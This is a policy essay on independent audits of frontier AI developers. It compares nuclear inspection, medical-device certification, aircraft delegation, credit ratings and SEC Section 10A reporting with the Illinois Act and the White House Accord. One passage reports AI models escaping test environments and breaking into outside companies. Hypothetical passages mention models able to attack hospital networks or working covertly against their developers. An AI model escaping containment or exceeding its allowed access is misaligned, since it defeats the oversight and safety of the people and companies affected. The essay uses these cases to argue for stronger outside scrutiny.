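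In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples containing traces of processed uranium at sites that Iran had never declared as nuclear. Iran gave unsatisfactory answers for years. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report, which he delivered at the end of May 2025. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. On June 12 the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

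The vote added authority that the inspectors did not have. Nineteen governments had voted for a ruling that Iran had broken a binding agreement, which made it possible to refer the case to the Security Council. They could also weigh questions outside an inspector's competence, such as whether to refer the case at once or leave time for diplomacy, and they chose to leave time.

Politics also disrupted the agency's inspections. Israel attacked Iran the next day, after planning the operation for months, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext for the attacks and suspended cooperation with it in July, so inspectors could no longer track the material they had been measuring. Grossi had to explain in interviews that they had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, although the resolution had not alleged one.

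The Board has also been slow and uneven. By November 2003 it knew that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years, but it avoided the word "non-compliance" while Britain, France and Germany negotiated, and did not make that finding until September 2005. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. The cases differed, because South Korea's quantities were tiny and it cooperated, but having allies on the Board probably helped too.

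Even so, because the inspectors and governors had separate roles, outsiders could compare the inspectors' account with the governors' ruling and see where the governors had been lenient or late. They could not have done this if the inspectors had negotiated the word "non-compliance" themselves. A developer's board worried about a product launch, or an attorney general facing an election, will also be under political pressure, and an auditor's separate statement of fact gives others a way to notice if that pressure affects the decision.

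The statute sets no deadline for the Board to rule, a serious omission for anyone copying the arrangement. In Iran's case, five or six years passed between the first samples and the vote. The Illinois Act is weaker still because it doesn't require the attorney general to act on a report.

### A certificate with legal effect

Certificates are attractive because they remove the wait. A regulator that trusts the certifier doesn't have to repeat the work, and a company knows when it may sell its product. But three well-known failures show the harm that relying on certificates can cause.

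#### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state.

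TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, from 1997. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone beforehand. The auditors did not inspect PIP's business records or test the implants, and the rules at the time did not clearly require them to. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

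TÜV Rheinland decided that PIP's documented design and production system met the rules. Surgeons and patients reasonably took the CE mark to mean that the implants themselves were safe. An AAL-1 audit of an AI developer would be open to the same misunderstanding, because it too relies mostly on documents and on what the company tells the auditor.

The EU responded with a 2017 regulation that required unannounced visits at least once every five years and tests of sample products. It brought experts from the European Commission and other member states into the vetting of notified bodies. It also made shopping around harder by requiring manufacturers to disclose any earlier application for the same assessment that another notified body had refused. Manufacturers still chose and paid the notified bodies that certified them. Many notified bodies did not seek or obtain designation under the new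 regulation, a backlog formed, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines so that hospitals would not lose existing devices.

#### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA certifies each new type of aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, an authorised unit of employees paid by the company made findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated more work to this unit as certification of the 737 MAX went on, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would prove that each part of the aircraft met the rules.

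The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the final version when it certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

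Delegation wasn't the only cause, since a government engineer with the same incomplete information might have approved the software too. But it put Boeing's authorised employees in a bad position, and 39% of those who responded to an internal survey in 2016 said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, place more weight on the FAA's own supervision, which they describe as grossly underfunded and inadequate. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported these problems before the crashes.

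In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each authorised employee individually and provided for fines against managers who interfere with them. It also barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2019, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This kind of partial, reversible delegation would suit AI auditors, whose reliability nobody can yet judge from experience.

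#### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, American regulators used recognised agencies' ratings in rules on what banks, brokers and funds could hold. The highest rating, triple-A, therefore worked like a licence to sell to those buyers. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that could not get its triple-A from one agency went to a more compliant competitor.

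Credit rating agencies were deciding how safe mortgage securities were, and they were badly wrong. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Lenders, investors and homeowners bore most of the losses.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced yearly inspections of credit rating agencies. It also ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the agencies' role instead of relying on them to improve. Congress had the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, study whether someone other than the bank selling a security should choose the agency that rates it. The SEC reported in 2012 and did not adopt that change, so the seller still usually chooses and pays the agency.

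### Freedman: keep the facts apart from coercion

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on IVOs. Scholl quotes him as arguing that licensed verifiers, working to standards set by government, could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an opt-in model for developers in which one body builds the AI system, another tests it and a third sets the standard.

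Freedman gives his reasons at more length in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, written with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into workable tests. AI companies have that knowledge, but they answer to shareholders even though they are choosing which risks everyone else will run. Hadfield and Freedman conclude that the government should set the minimum standards, write the liability rules and license the verifiers, and that the verifiers should design and run the tests.

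This division resembles the NTSB's, but airlines don't choose or pay the NTSB, and a good report gives them no legal advantage. An Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman cite would have courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed independent verification organization, unless the other side showed otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman also expect insurers to charge verified developers less, and they want public buyers to be able to require verification. With these benefits at stake, the verifier is issuing a certificate, and it faces the same pressures that TÜV Rheinland and Moody's faced.

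One of their own precedents, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), makes the separation look even harder. FINRA is a private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. It is a respectable model of delegation, but not of separating fact-finding from coercion, because it also writes rules, fines brokers and can expel them.

Scholl calls Freedman's idea of insulation from politics fanciful. He points out that vaccines are safe and have still become a political issue. The IAEA's experience supports him, since its inspectors ended up in the middle of a war. But their samples from Iran showed the same particles before and after the vote, and anyone could use them as evidence. Freedman promises too much when he speaks of insulation, but it is possible and worthwhile to keep a finding visibly separate from the decision based on it.

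Recent incidents give him a stronger argument. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) observe in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. The incidents are a good reason to let outsiders search a developer's logs. But an auditor whose role is limited to establishing facts could do that, so the incidents don't by themselves support giving the verifier's approval legal effect.

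Freedman and Hadfield also compare AI developers with Boeing, which would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. But a second approval helps only if the approver has examined the product itself. Although the FAA separately approved the 737 MAX, its approval gave little protection against MCAS because the agency depended on Boeing for its understanding of the software.

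### Hadfield and Clark: private regulators that can impose penalties

Hadfield's proposal with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes much further than Freedman's. They propose "regulatory markets", in which the government would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The contract and a government authorisation would together let that regulator impose requirements and collect fines. One private firm could find the skipped test, decide that skipping it broke the rules, order the developer to run it and fine the developer.

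The government would set the required results and let the private regulators choose the methods. For AI that might help someone make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark imagine a panel of experts that licenses testing companies. Each applicant would have to show that its methods justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. Developers would have to hire a licensed company by a set date. The companies would compete on cost and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licences would protect quality.

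With the power to fine, a private regulator could use a schedule of smaller penalties to respond to a breach in proportion. A certifier that can only grant or refuse approval has to choose between overlooking one skipped test and stopping a product worth billions. It will usually overlook the test, particularly if refusing would also mean losing the client. Scholl notes that Fathom's version leaves out fines of this kind.

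A private regulator would still be fining its own customer. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators fairly easily, since switching keeps prices down and encourages innovation. Banks got their triple-A ratings by using the same freedom to choose among rating agencies. The European rule on disclosing earlier refusals would help, because a new regulator would at least know why the developer had left the old one.

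Hadfield and Clark also admit that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market for private regulators, because each regulator needs several clients. Six companies signed the White House Accord. If three regulators shared them equally, each would have two clients and could lose half its business by fining one of them.

The model also depends on the government being able to measure results. Officials could do this for self-driving cars by comparing accident rates under different regulators, but there is no comparable rate for catastrophes that have not yet happened. Mortgage ratings looked fine for years and then failed together, and a lenient AI regulator might have an equally good record until the first disaster. The government would have to rely on expert judgement instead, so it would need people able to tell a good test from a poor one. Hadfield and Clark accept that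 their scheme reduces this need without removing it.

They cite the 737 MAX and the credit ratings as warnings of what happens when governments neglect oversight. The rating agencies, they write, had no formal oversight and were deliberately shielded from liability. Congress did let the SEC register and inspect the agencies from 2006, but that was too late to affect most of the bad ratings. Their remedy is well-funded supervision with a credible threat to revoke licences. That is surely necessary, but PIP suggests that a certifier under formal supervision can still miss a fraud for years. A German authority had designated TÜV Rheinland, yet French inspectors found the silicone before it did.

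### Scholl: a market will favour speed and low cost

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks licensed verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price, because anything else is bad business. His main evidence is the credit rating agencies. An agency that refused to go along would have lost market share immediately, while the penalties for going along were about a decade away and too small to threaten its survival. The settlement dates fit that delay, as Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017.

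He adds that accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A government that had licensed three AI verifiers would also find it hard to close one.

Customers may not correct the problem either. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because their own building could burn. A company that buys access to an AI model may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. This is the most original part of Scholl's argument. Freedman and Hadfield hope that verification will become a trusted signal, but that doesn't resolve this problem.

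AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar objection to developers choosing and paying their verifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own capital at stake. An insurer would have more reason than a verifier paid by the hour to assess the risk accurately, at least up to the limit of the policy. But insurers need information to set a price, and Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside source of it for catastrophic AI risk. Insurance would therefore increase demand for auditors who establish facts.

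Scholl is less convincing on random assignment, the usual proposal for stopping companies from picking a lenient auditor. He objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar scheme in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). They assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors the factories had hired in the usual way, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, so auditors can compete for something other than clients. A judgement about an AI model is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, but a second auditor can easily repeat the search for a test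 log.

His argument is also weaker against an auditor who only reports facts. A developer might still prefer an incurious auditor, but it gains less from a favourable report if the report doesn't help it make a sale or give it a legal defence.

### Which conclusions could safely carry legal effect

Together, the cases favour a narrow use of certificates for frontier AI. An auditor could certify that a developer ran a named test on a named version before a certain date, provided that the auditor saw the original log and another auditor could check it again. A regulator might reasonably require such a certificate before release. But if an auditor certified that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, no log or repeated test could show that the auditor was wrong until it was too late. A public body should decide such questions, using the auditor's evidence and, if it wants one, the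 auditor's opinion.

Some of the fact-finding may also need public staff. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, including aircraft certification, financial reporting and nuclear plant cybersecurity. Public bodies generally did more of the work where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were invasive and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could audit governance and security and run tests that don't require such access.

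That pattern is informative, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked, and they left out enforcement. Aviation was one of the sectors with heavy public involvement, yet regulators certified the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice. Public certifiers need supervision, as private ones do. For private AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke their accreditation under government-approved standards.

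### Signs that the role is too wide or too narrow

A law will rarely get the auditor's reach right at the first attempt, so whoever runs the arrangement should watch how people behave once it starts. An auditor probably has too much power if:

- **The regulator's file contains the certificate and little else.** Ask officials to explain, without the auditor present, why the model was fit for release. If they can't, the auditor has in effect made their decision.
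- Developers change auditors after a critical draft, or an auditor with several years of clients has never refused one of them a certificate.
- Engineers bring lawyers to routine interviews, and the company argues about a word such as "material" because a launch depends on it.
- The report approves a trade-off between benefits and danger that no evidence available to the auditor could settle.

Giving an auditor too little power is a harder mistake to notice than giving it too much, because a weak auditor seldom causes a public dispute. If the same skipped test appears in two successive reports and the developer hasn't explained why, recommendations alone are not enough. The remedy may be as small as requiring the developer to reply within 90 days, or it may require a body that must rule by a fixed date.

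It is also a bad sign if a board or regulator calls the auditor to ask what the report means. The auditor may have listed facts without relating them to any promise or rule, perhaps because the law allows nothing more. In that case, the auditor should give a written opinion on compliance that the developer can read and answer and the deciding body can reject.

It is dangerous if an auditor learns in March that a model can break into hospital networks and has no one to tell until the annual report in December. The auditor needs a right to warn a named authority immediately, even if the law gives the auditor no say over what that authority does next.

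## Getting the report to the body that must act

Whoever designs an audit arrangement also has to decide who receives the report first, who sees all of it, whether the developer may correct it, how long each step may take, and what the auditor does if nobody reacts.

A developer that receives the report first can run a missing test the same week, or produce a log that the auditor thought did not exist. But it also controls when and in what form the finding reaches anyone else. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by having an IVO report to the government and the developer at the same time. Any mistake in the report would then reach the government too, so the developer should see a draft beforehand and have a short, fixed time to comment.

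Readers also need different amounts of detail. A hospital that uses the model mainly needs to know that it is unsafe, but a board deciding whether to switch the model off needs to know what it did and how. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted copy.

What the auditor can do when no one acts on a finding matters most if the other choices turn out badly. The auditor is often the only outsider who knows about the finding, so a developer that ignores it risks little if the auditor has to keep quiet. American financial auditors have had a procedure for this situation since 1996.

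### Section 10A: from management to the SEC

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The section sets out a sequence of steps that starts when the auditor of a company's financial statements comes across information suggesting an illegal act, meaning a violation of any law or any rule with the force of law.

1. The auditor decides whether the illegal act probably happened and what it could cost the company in fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows too. This is a committee of directors, independent of management, who hire and oversee the auditor.
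2. The auditor sees how the company responds. It must report directly to the full board if the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, if neither management nor the board has secured a timely and appropriate remedy, and if the auditor expects that failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.
3. The board has one business day after receiving this report to notify the SEC. It must give the auditor a copy of the notice within the same day.
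4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor may resign instead of staying on, but it still has to send the report by the same deadline.

A missing copy of the board's notice to the SEC is enough to trigger the auditor's own duty, so the auditor does not have to investigate whether the board sent the notice. The auditor also cannot resign quietly and leave the problem to a successor.

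The law also bars private suits against an audit firm over a finding or conclusion in a report that it sends to the SEC under these rules. A firm that wilfully fails to send one can face a civil penalty, as can anyone else who caused the failure. The SEC keeps the reports confidential because they are meant to help its enforcement staff, so a mistaken report does less damage to the company.

A change of auditor triggers a separate notice to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) that when an auditor resigned or was dismissed, the company had five business days to tell the SEC and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in fiscal year 2002, roughly half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing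 public companies. SEC staff read the notices partly to find cases in which somebody should have filed a Section 10A report. The Illinois Act requires no such notice, so a developer could replace a troublesome auditor halfway through the year without telling the state.

Section 10A itself would rarely bring a skipped AI test to a regulator's attention. If the financial auditor of a listed developer learned that the company had broken the Illinois Act, she would probably have to tell management and the audit committee. She would rarely have to go further, because a $1 million penalty is hardly material to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A version for AI would need a different threshold, such as a serious danger to the public or a breach of a safety promise that the company refuses to correct.

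### How often anyone has used it

Very few reports have reached the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) counted six through December 14, 1999. When GAO repeated the count, the total had reached 29 by May 15, 2003. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) puts the current figure at fewer than ten a year. That is too few for the reporting rule to qualify as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork law, and the SEC let the rule's approval expire in 2021.

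Representatives of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional body, told GAO that the SEC receives few reports because boards usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it, which ends the procedure before anyone has to notify the SEC. SEC officials agreed that this happened, but thought the number of reports might also be low because auditors were deciding that no report was necessary. The accountants rejected that explanation.

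The enforcement record gives the SEC some support. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report. Six had ended in settlements, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. So at least some of the auditors who didn't report probably should have. But these are only the cases the SEC discovered and chose to pursue, so they don't show how common the failure was.

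Some auditors never see the illegal act. PCAOB's *A Return to Roots* points out that a standard audit normally includes no procedures designed to detect illegal acts. The U.S. Code requires such procedures only for acts with a direct and material effect on the amounts in the financial statements. A frontier AI audit meant mainly to check safety promises should find more breaches than a standard audit finds illegal acts, so an AI version of Section 10A might produce more reports.

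When reports did arrive, the SEC used them. Of the 29 companies named by May 2003, eight had faced SEC action and ten were under investigation. The SEC had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. Still, the procedure was not the SEC's main source of information about bad accounting. Its enforcement division processed about 600 cases in a single year, and around 140 of them involved accounting or auditing.

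The count does not show how often the threat of a report made a board act, because the SEC receives no report when the threat works. Someone would have to count the warnings that auditors gave to management and audit committees, then check how many led the company to fix the problem. An AI law could require auditors to publish those totals without naming their clients. But there are only about six frontier developers, so readers might easily guess which companies the totals described.

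### The Illinois route

Illinois has the auditor report to the developer and names no one else for the auditor to report to. The developer must send its redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency within 30 days, and must also publish that copy with a summary. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify who inside the company must receive the report, so a compliance manager could handle the whole process without showing the report to a director.

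The developer makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not remove information just because it is embarrassing, but it makes the first judgment about what is necessary. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

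The Act gives the attorney general no direct right to the report's full text. The developer must give the attorney general and the agency access to the report on request, but "with redactions". The copy that the developer sends automatically may contain "appropriate" redactions, a word the Act does not define, whereas the copy available on request may contain only redactions that fall under the listed grounds. The attorney general could therefore use a request to challenge a redaction that protects only the company's reputation.

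Another part of the Act assumes that the state may sometimes hold more. It exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report, and any of the auditor's working papers, that come into the possession of the agency or the attorney general. But an exemption that keeps a document confidential once the state has it is not a power to demand the document. The attorney general would have to obtain it in one of three ways:

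- The developer could agree to hand it over, perhaps to avoid a public dispute or as part of a settlement.
- The attorney general could investigate under another law. The Illinois consumer fraud statute, for instance, allows demands for documents when a company appears to have deceived customers, but a skipped internal test might not qualify.
- The attorney general could sue under the Act and ask for the report in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to produce relevant evidence. A judge could order the state's lawyers to keep it secret.

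The lawsuit is the most dependable of these routes, but the attorney general needs enough facts to start a case, and the developer may have redacted exactly those facts. The attorney general could sue over the redactions themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to publish or transmit a compliant document among the breaches that carry a penalty, and the attorney general could argue that a report with unjustified redactions isn't compliant.

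The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The Act sets no similar rule for the auditor's notes, and it lets the developer stop the auditor from copying or keeping company material. If a case depends on a test log, the developer may hold the only copy.

### One finding on two timelines

Suppose an auditor confirms that a model the developer's staff already use can break into hospital networks, and that the developer never ran the test it promised in its framework. Managers say they will look into it, but they leave the model running.

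The middle column of the table shows a hypothetical law that copies Section 10A for AI, with serious danger to the public in place of a material effect on the accounts. The right-hand column follows the Illinois Act. Section 10A sets two of the intervals, at one business day each, and the Illinois Act sets one, at 30 days. The other intervals are assumptions.

| Day | Section 10A's steps, adapted to AI | Illinois Act |
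|---|---|---|
| 0 | Auditor confirms the finding. | Auditor confirms the finding. |
| 2 | Auditor tells management and the audit committee. **Possible stall:** "as soon as practicable" is not a date. | Auditor may tell managers, but has no duty to warn anyone before the report. |
| 16 | Auditor concludes that nobody has acted and reports to the full board. **Possible stall:** the auditor keeps accepting promises of a fix. | The audit continues. |
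| 17 | Board must notify the regulator and send the auditor a copy of the notice. | The audit continues. |
| 18 | If no copy has arrived, the auditor sends its report to the regulator. | The audit continues. |
| 91 | | Auditor delivers the report to the developer. **Possible stall:** the auditor has no deadline for finishing. |
| 121 | | Developer must publish the redacted report and send it to the state. **Possible stall:** the decisive fact is missing. |
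| 151 | | A state lawyer reads the report, asks for more and gets a redacted copy. **Possible stall:** nobody has to read it. |
| After 151 | | Attorney general investigates under another law, sues or drops the matter. |

The regulator in the middle column learns of the danger 103 days before the Illinois attorney general does, and gets the auditor's own account if the board does not report it. Most of the uncertainty in that column comes before day 16. An auditor who wants to keep the client can always decide to give management another week, so an AI law should set a date by which the auditor must go to the board if the danger remains. Fourteen days might be reasonable for a missing document, but it is far too long for a model that could shut down a hospital.

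One advantage of the Illinois route is that the yearly report must describe a material deviation even if the developer has since withdrawn the model. Under the procedure in the middle column, a withdrawal on day 10 would end the process, and the regulator would never hear about the breach. A prosecutor who found a similar deviation the next year would know from the Illinois report that it was not the first. The state could therefore keep the yearly report as a record and add a faster warning for urgent problems.

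### When the draft gets softer

A developer that can correct a draft report can also argue about its wording. A finding that "the company did not run the test" might become "documentation of the test was incomplete", which suggests a filing problem. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about outside assessments rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They would limit a company's corrections to factual errors.

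The Illinois Act does not mention drafts. Its 30-day deadline runs from when the developer receives the audit report, so a developer could keep a document marked "draft" under discussion for months without missing the deadline. Anyone who knew when the auditor finished interviewing staff could notice the delay. To detect softening, someone would have to compare versions and find a weaker conclusion with no new evidence behind it.

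A useful rule would give the developer ten working days to comment and require the auditor to keep a list of every finding it dropped or weakened, with the evidence that justified the change. Financial auditing has a partial precedent. Auditors must give the audit committee their important written communications with management, including a list of the differences the company has not adjusted in its accounts.

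Developers could fairly object that early drafts contain suspicions that turn out to be wrong, which a hostile lawyer could later quote. An auditor who expects this may write less down or settle the wording with the company by telephone. The list should therefore cover only conclusions that the auditor has formally put to the company, and the auditor should confirm in writing any telephone discussion of them. Some bargaining would still go unrecorded, but hiding it would take more effort.

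### When the decisive fact is under a black bar

A redacted report can be accurate but useless if it leaves out details the attorney general needs. For example, if it states that the developer did not run a test on a model but blacks out the names of both, the attorney general can't match the omission to a promise in the company's framework. Giving the same general reason for every redaction is also a warning sign. A simple check is whether a reader can tell what the company promised, what it did instead, when, and whether the problem continues.

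The obvious remedy is for the auditor to send the full text directly to the regulator while the public gets a redacted version. The regulator could then decide whether each redaction protects a real secret. Illinois's exemption from public records requests already provides part of the necessary protection.

Developers have a serious case against this. A full report on a model's ability to attack hospitals might explain how to do it, and a report on the company's security might explain how to breach it. Exempting the report from records requests doesn't protect it from hackers or careless officials. Each additional office that holds a copy is another place it can leak from, and a developer cannot make a training method secret again once a competitor has seen it. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, also accept that many safety and security details are legitimately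 confidential.

Those arguments justify strict handling, but not letting the company under investigation decide what the investigator may read. Officials could read the most dangerous pages in a secure room on the developer's premises, without taking copies. The Illinois Act already allows developers to impose that condition on auditors. The auditor could also put attack instructions in a separate annex, so that the main report states plainly what the model did without explaining how to repeat it.

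A lawyer who can read the report but not copy it will find it harder to prove a case with it, and would need a judge to order its production under seal. Legislators might also struggle to get even read-only access into law. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), some industry groups, including TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, contested the audit requirement itself during the debate in the General Assembly.

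### When the auditor may not speak

In Illinois, the developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor and restrict note-taking. The audit section makes no exception for talking to the attorney general. The whistleblower section does not clearly fill the gap, because it protects employees who assess or manage safety risks and does not mention outside auditors. The developer's own safety engineers may therefore be freer to report a skipped test than the auditor who discovered it.

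This failure is hard to see from outside. The attorney general might notice that an auditor refuses to explain a vague sentence or to say why it resigned. It is easier to check, before the audit begins, whether the contract lets the auditor contact a public authority without the developer's permission.

A law could make any clause that forbids an auditor from contacting the regulator unenforceable, and protect the auditor from private suits over what it reports, as Section 10A does. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. But permission alone is probably too weak, because an auditor who chooses to contact the regulator may lose the client and deter future ones. A legal duty to report would let the auditor explain to current and future clients that it had no choice.

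The usual objections to a duty to report are that it makes engineers guarded and encourages nervous auditors to report everything. The risk of guarded engineers is real, and it is a reason to limit the duty to serious findings that the company has had a chance to correct, except in an emergency. Over-reporting looks less likely, because auditors under Section 10A still seem to report too little, even though they have a duty to report and face penalties for ignoring it.

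### When the model has already gone

An annual report may describe a model that the developer retired months ago. The developer can then reply that the problem no longer exists, which may be true of the model but not of the process used to approve its release. If the replacement has the same weakness, the report may falsely reassure readers because its recommendations refer only to the retired model.

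Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor might write, for example, that a model is safe for internal use as long as it has no access to outside networks. If engineers connect it to the internet, the conclusion no longer applies and a new review begins. Major releases and serious incidents would also trigger reviews, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes between reviews.

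Reviews triggered by changes would cost more than a yearly audit, and a badly chosen trigger could require a new review every week. If only large changes count, someone has to decide which changes are large, and engineers who called the spring update minor would probably not have reported it. The contract should therefore name specific events, such as a new set of model weights or wider network access, and let the auditor check the release log directly instead of waiting for the developer to announce a change.

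## How a developer's board and owners should decide

Six AI companies have promised to send their auditors' reports to an independent committee of each company's board. Their executives made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. A board can dismiss a chief executive or hold back a model without a judge's approval, so a committee that took a finding seriously could act on it the same day. But the owners who choose the directors profit when the model is released.

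### What the signatories promised

The Accord fits on one page. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The main concerns are cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that get into technical systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
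3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

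The Accord doesn't specify who picks the auditor, what makes an auditor independent or whether anyone outside the company can read the report. It also has no rules on how the committee should work or what it must do about a serious finding. If the committee in the earlier example read that nobody had tested the spring model, then moved on to the next agenda item, the company would have broken a promise that Trump called "morally binding" but would face no penalty under the Accord.

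Without a definition of independence, a firm could audit controls it helped to design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different rigor. She runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her warning is correct.

The December deadline is firmer for hiring the auditor than for convening the committee, which CNA reports the companies only "will aim" to do on time. The companies also have until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, so an auditor could start work before a company has settled the standards to audit against.

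OpenAI started earlier. On November 16 it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI also offered access to unreleased models, source code and training data. The four assessors have different jobs. For example, Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

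OpenAI kept a lot of control over this work. It selects the employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

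Some of these limits are reasonable, since an outsider with unrestricted access to the company could leak its secrets. But if managers choose the interviews, they can shape the report, and the directors who read it won't know what is missing. A board committee should therefore make those choices.

### How the committee should handle a report

The committee should hire the auditor, set the audit's scope and fee, and be the only body that can end the contract. Audit committees at listed American companies already do this for financial auditors. The internal audit team also needs to report directly to the committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a chief audit executive reports directly to the board and the board approves the plan of what to audit.

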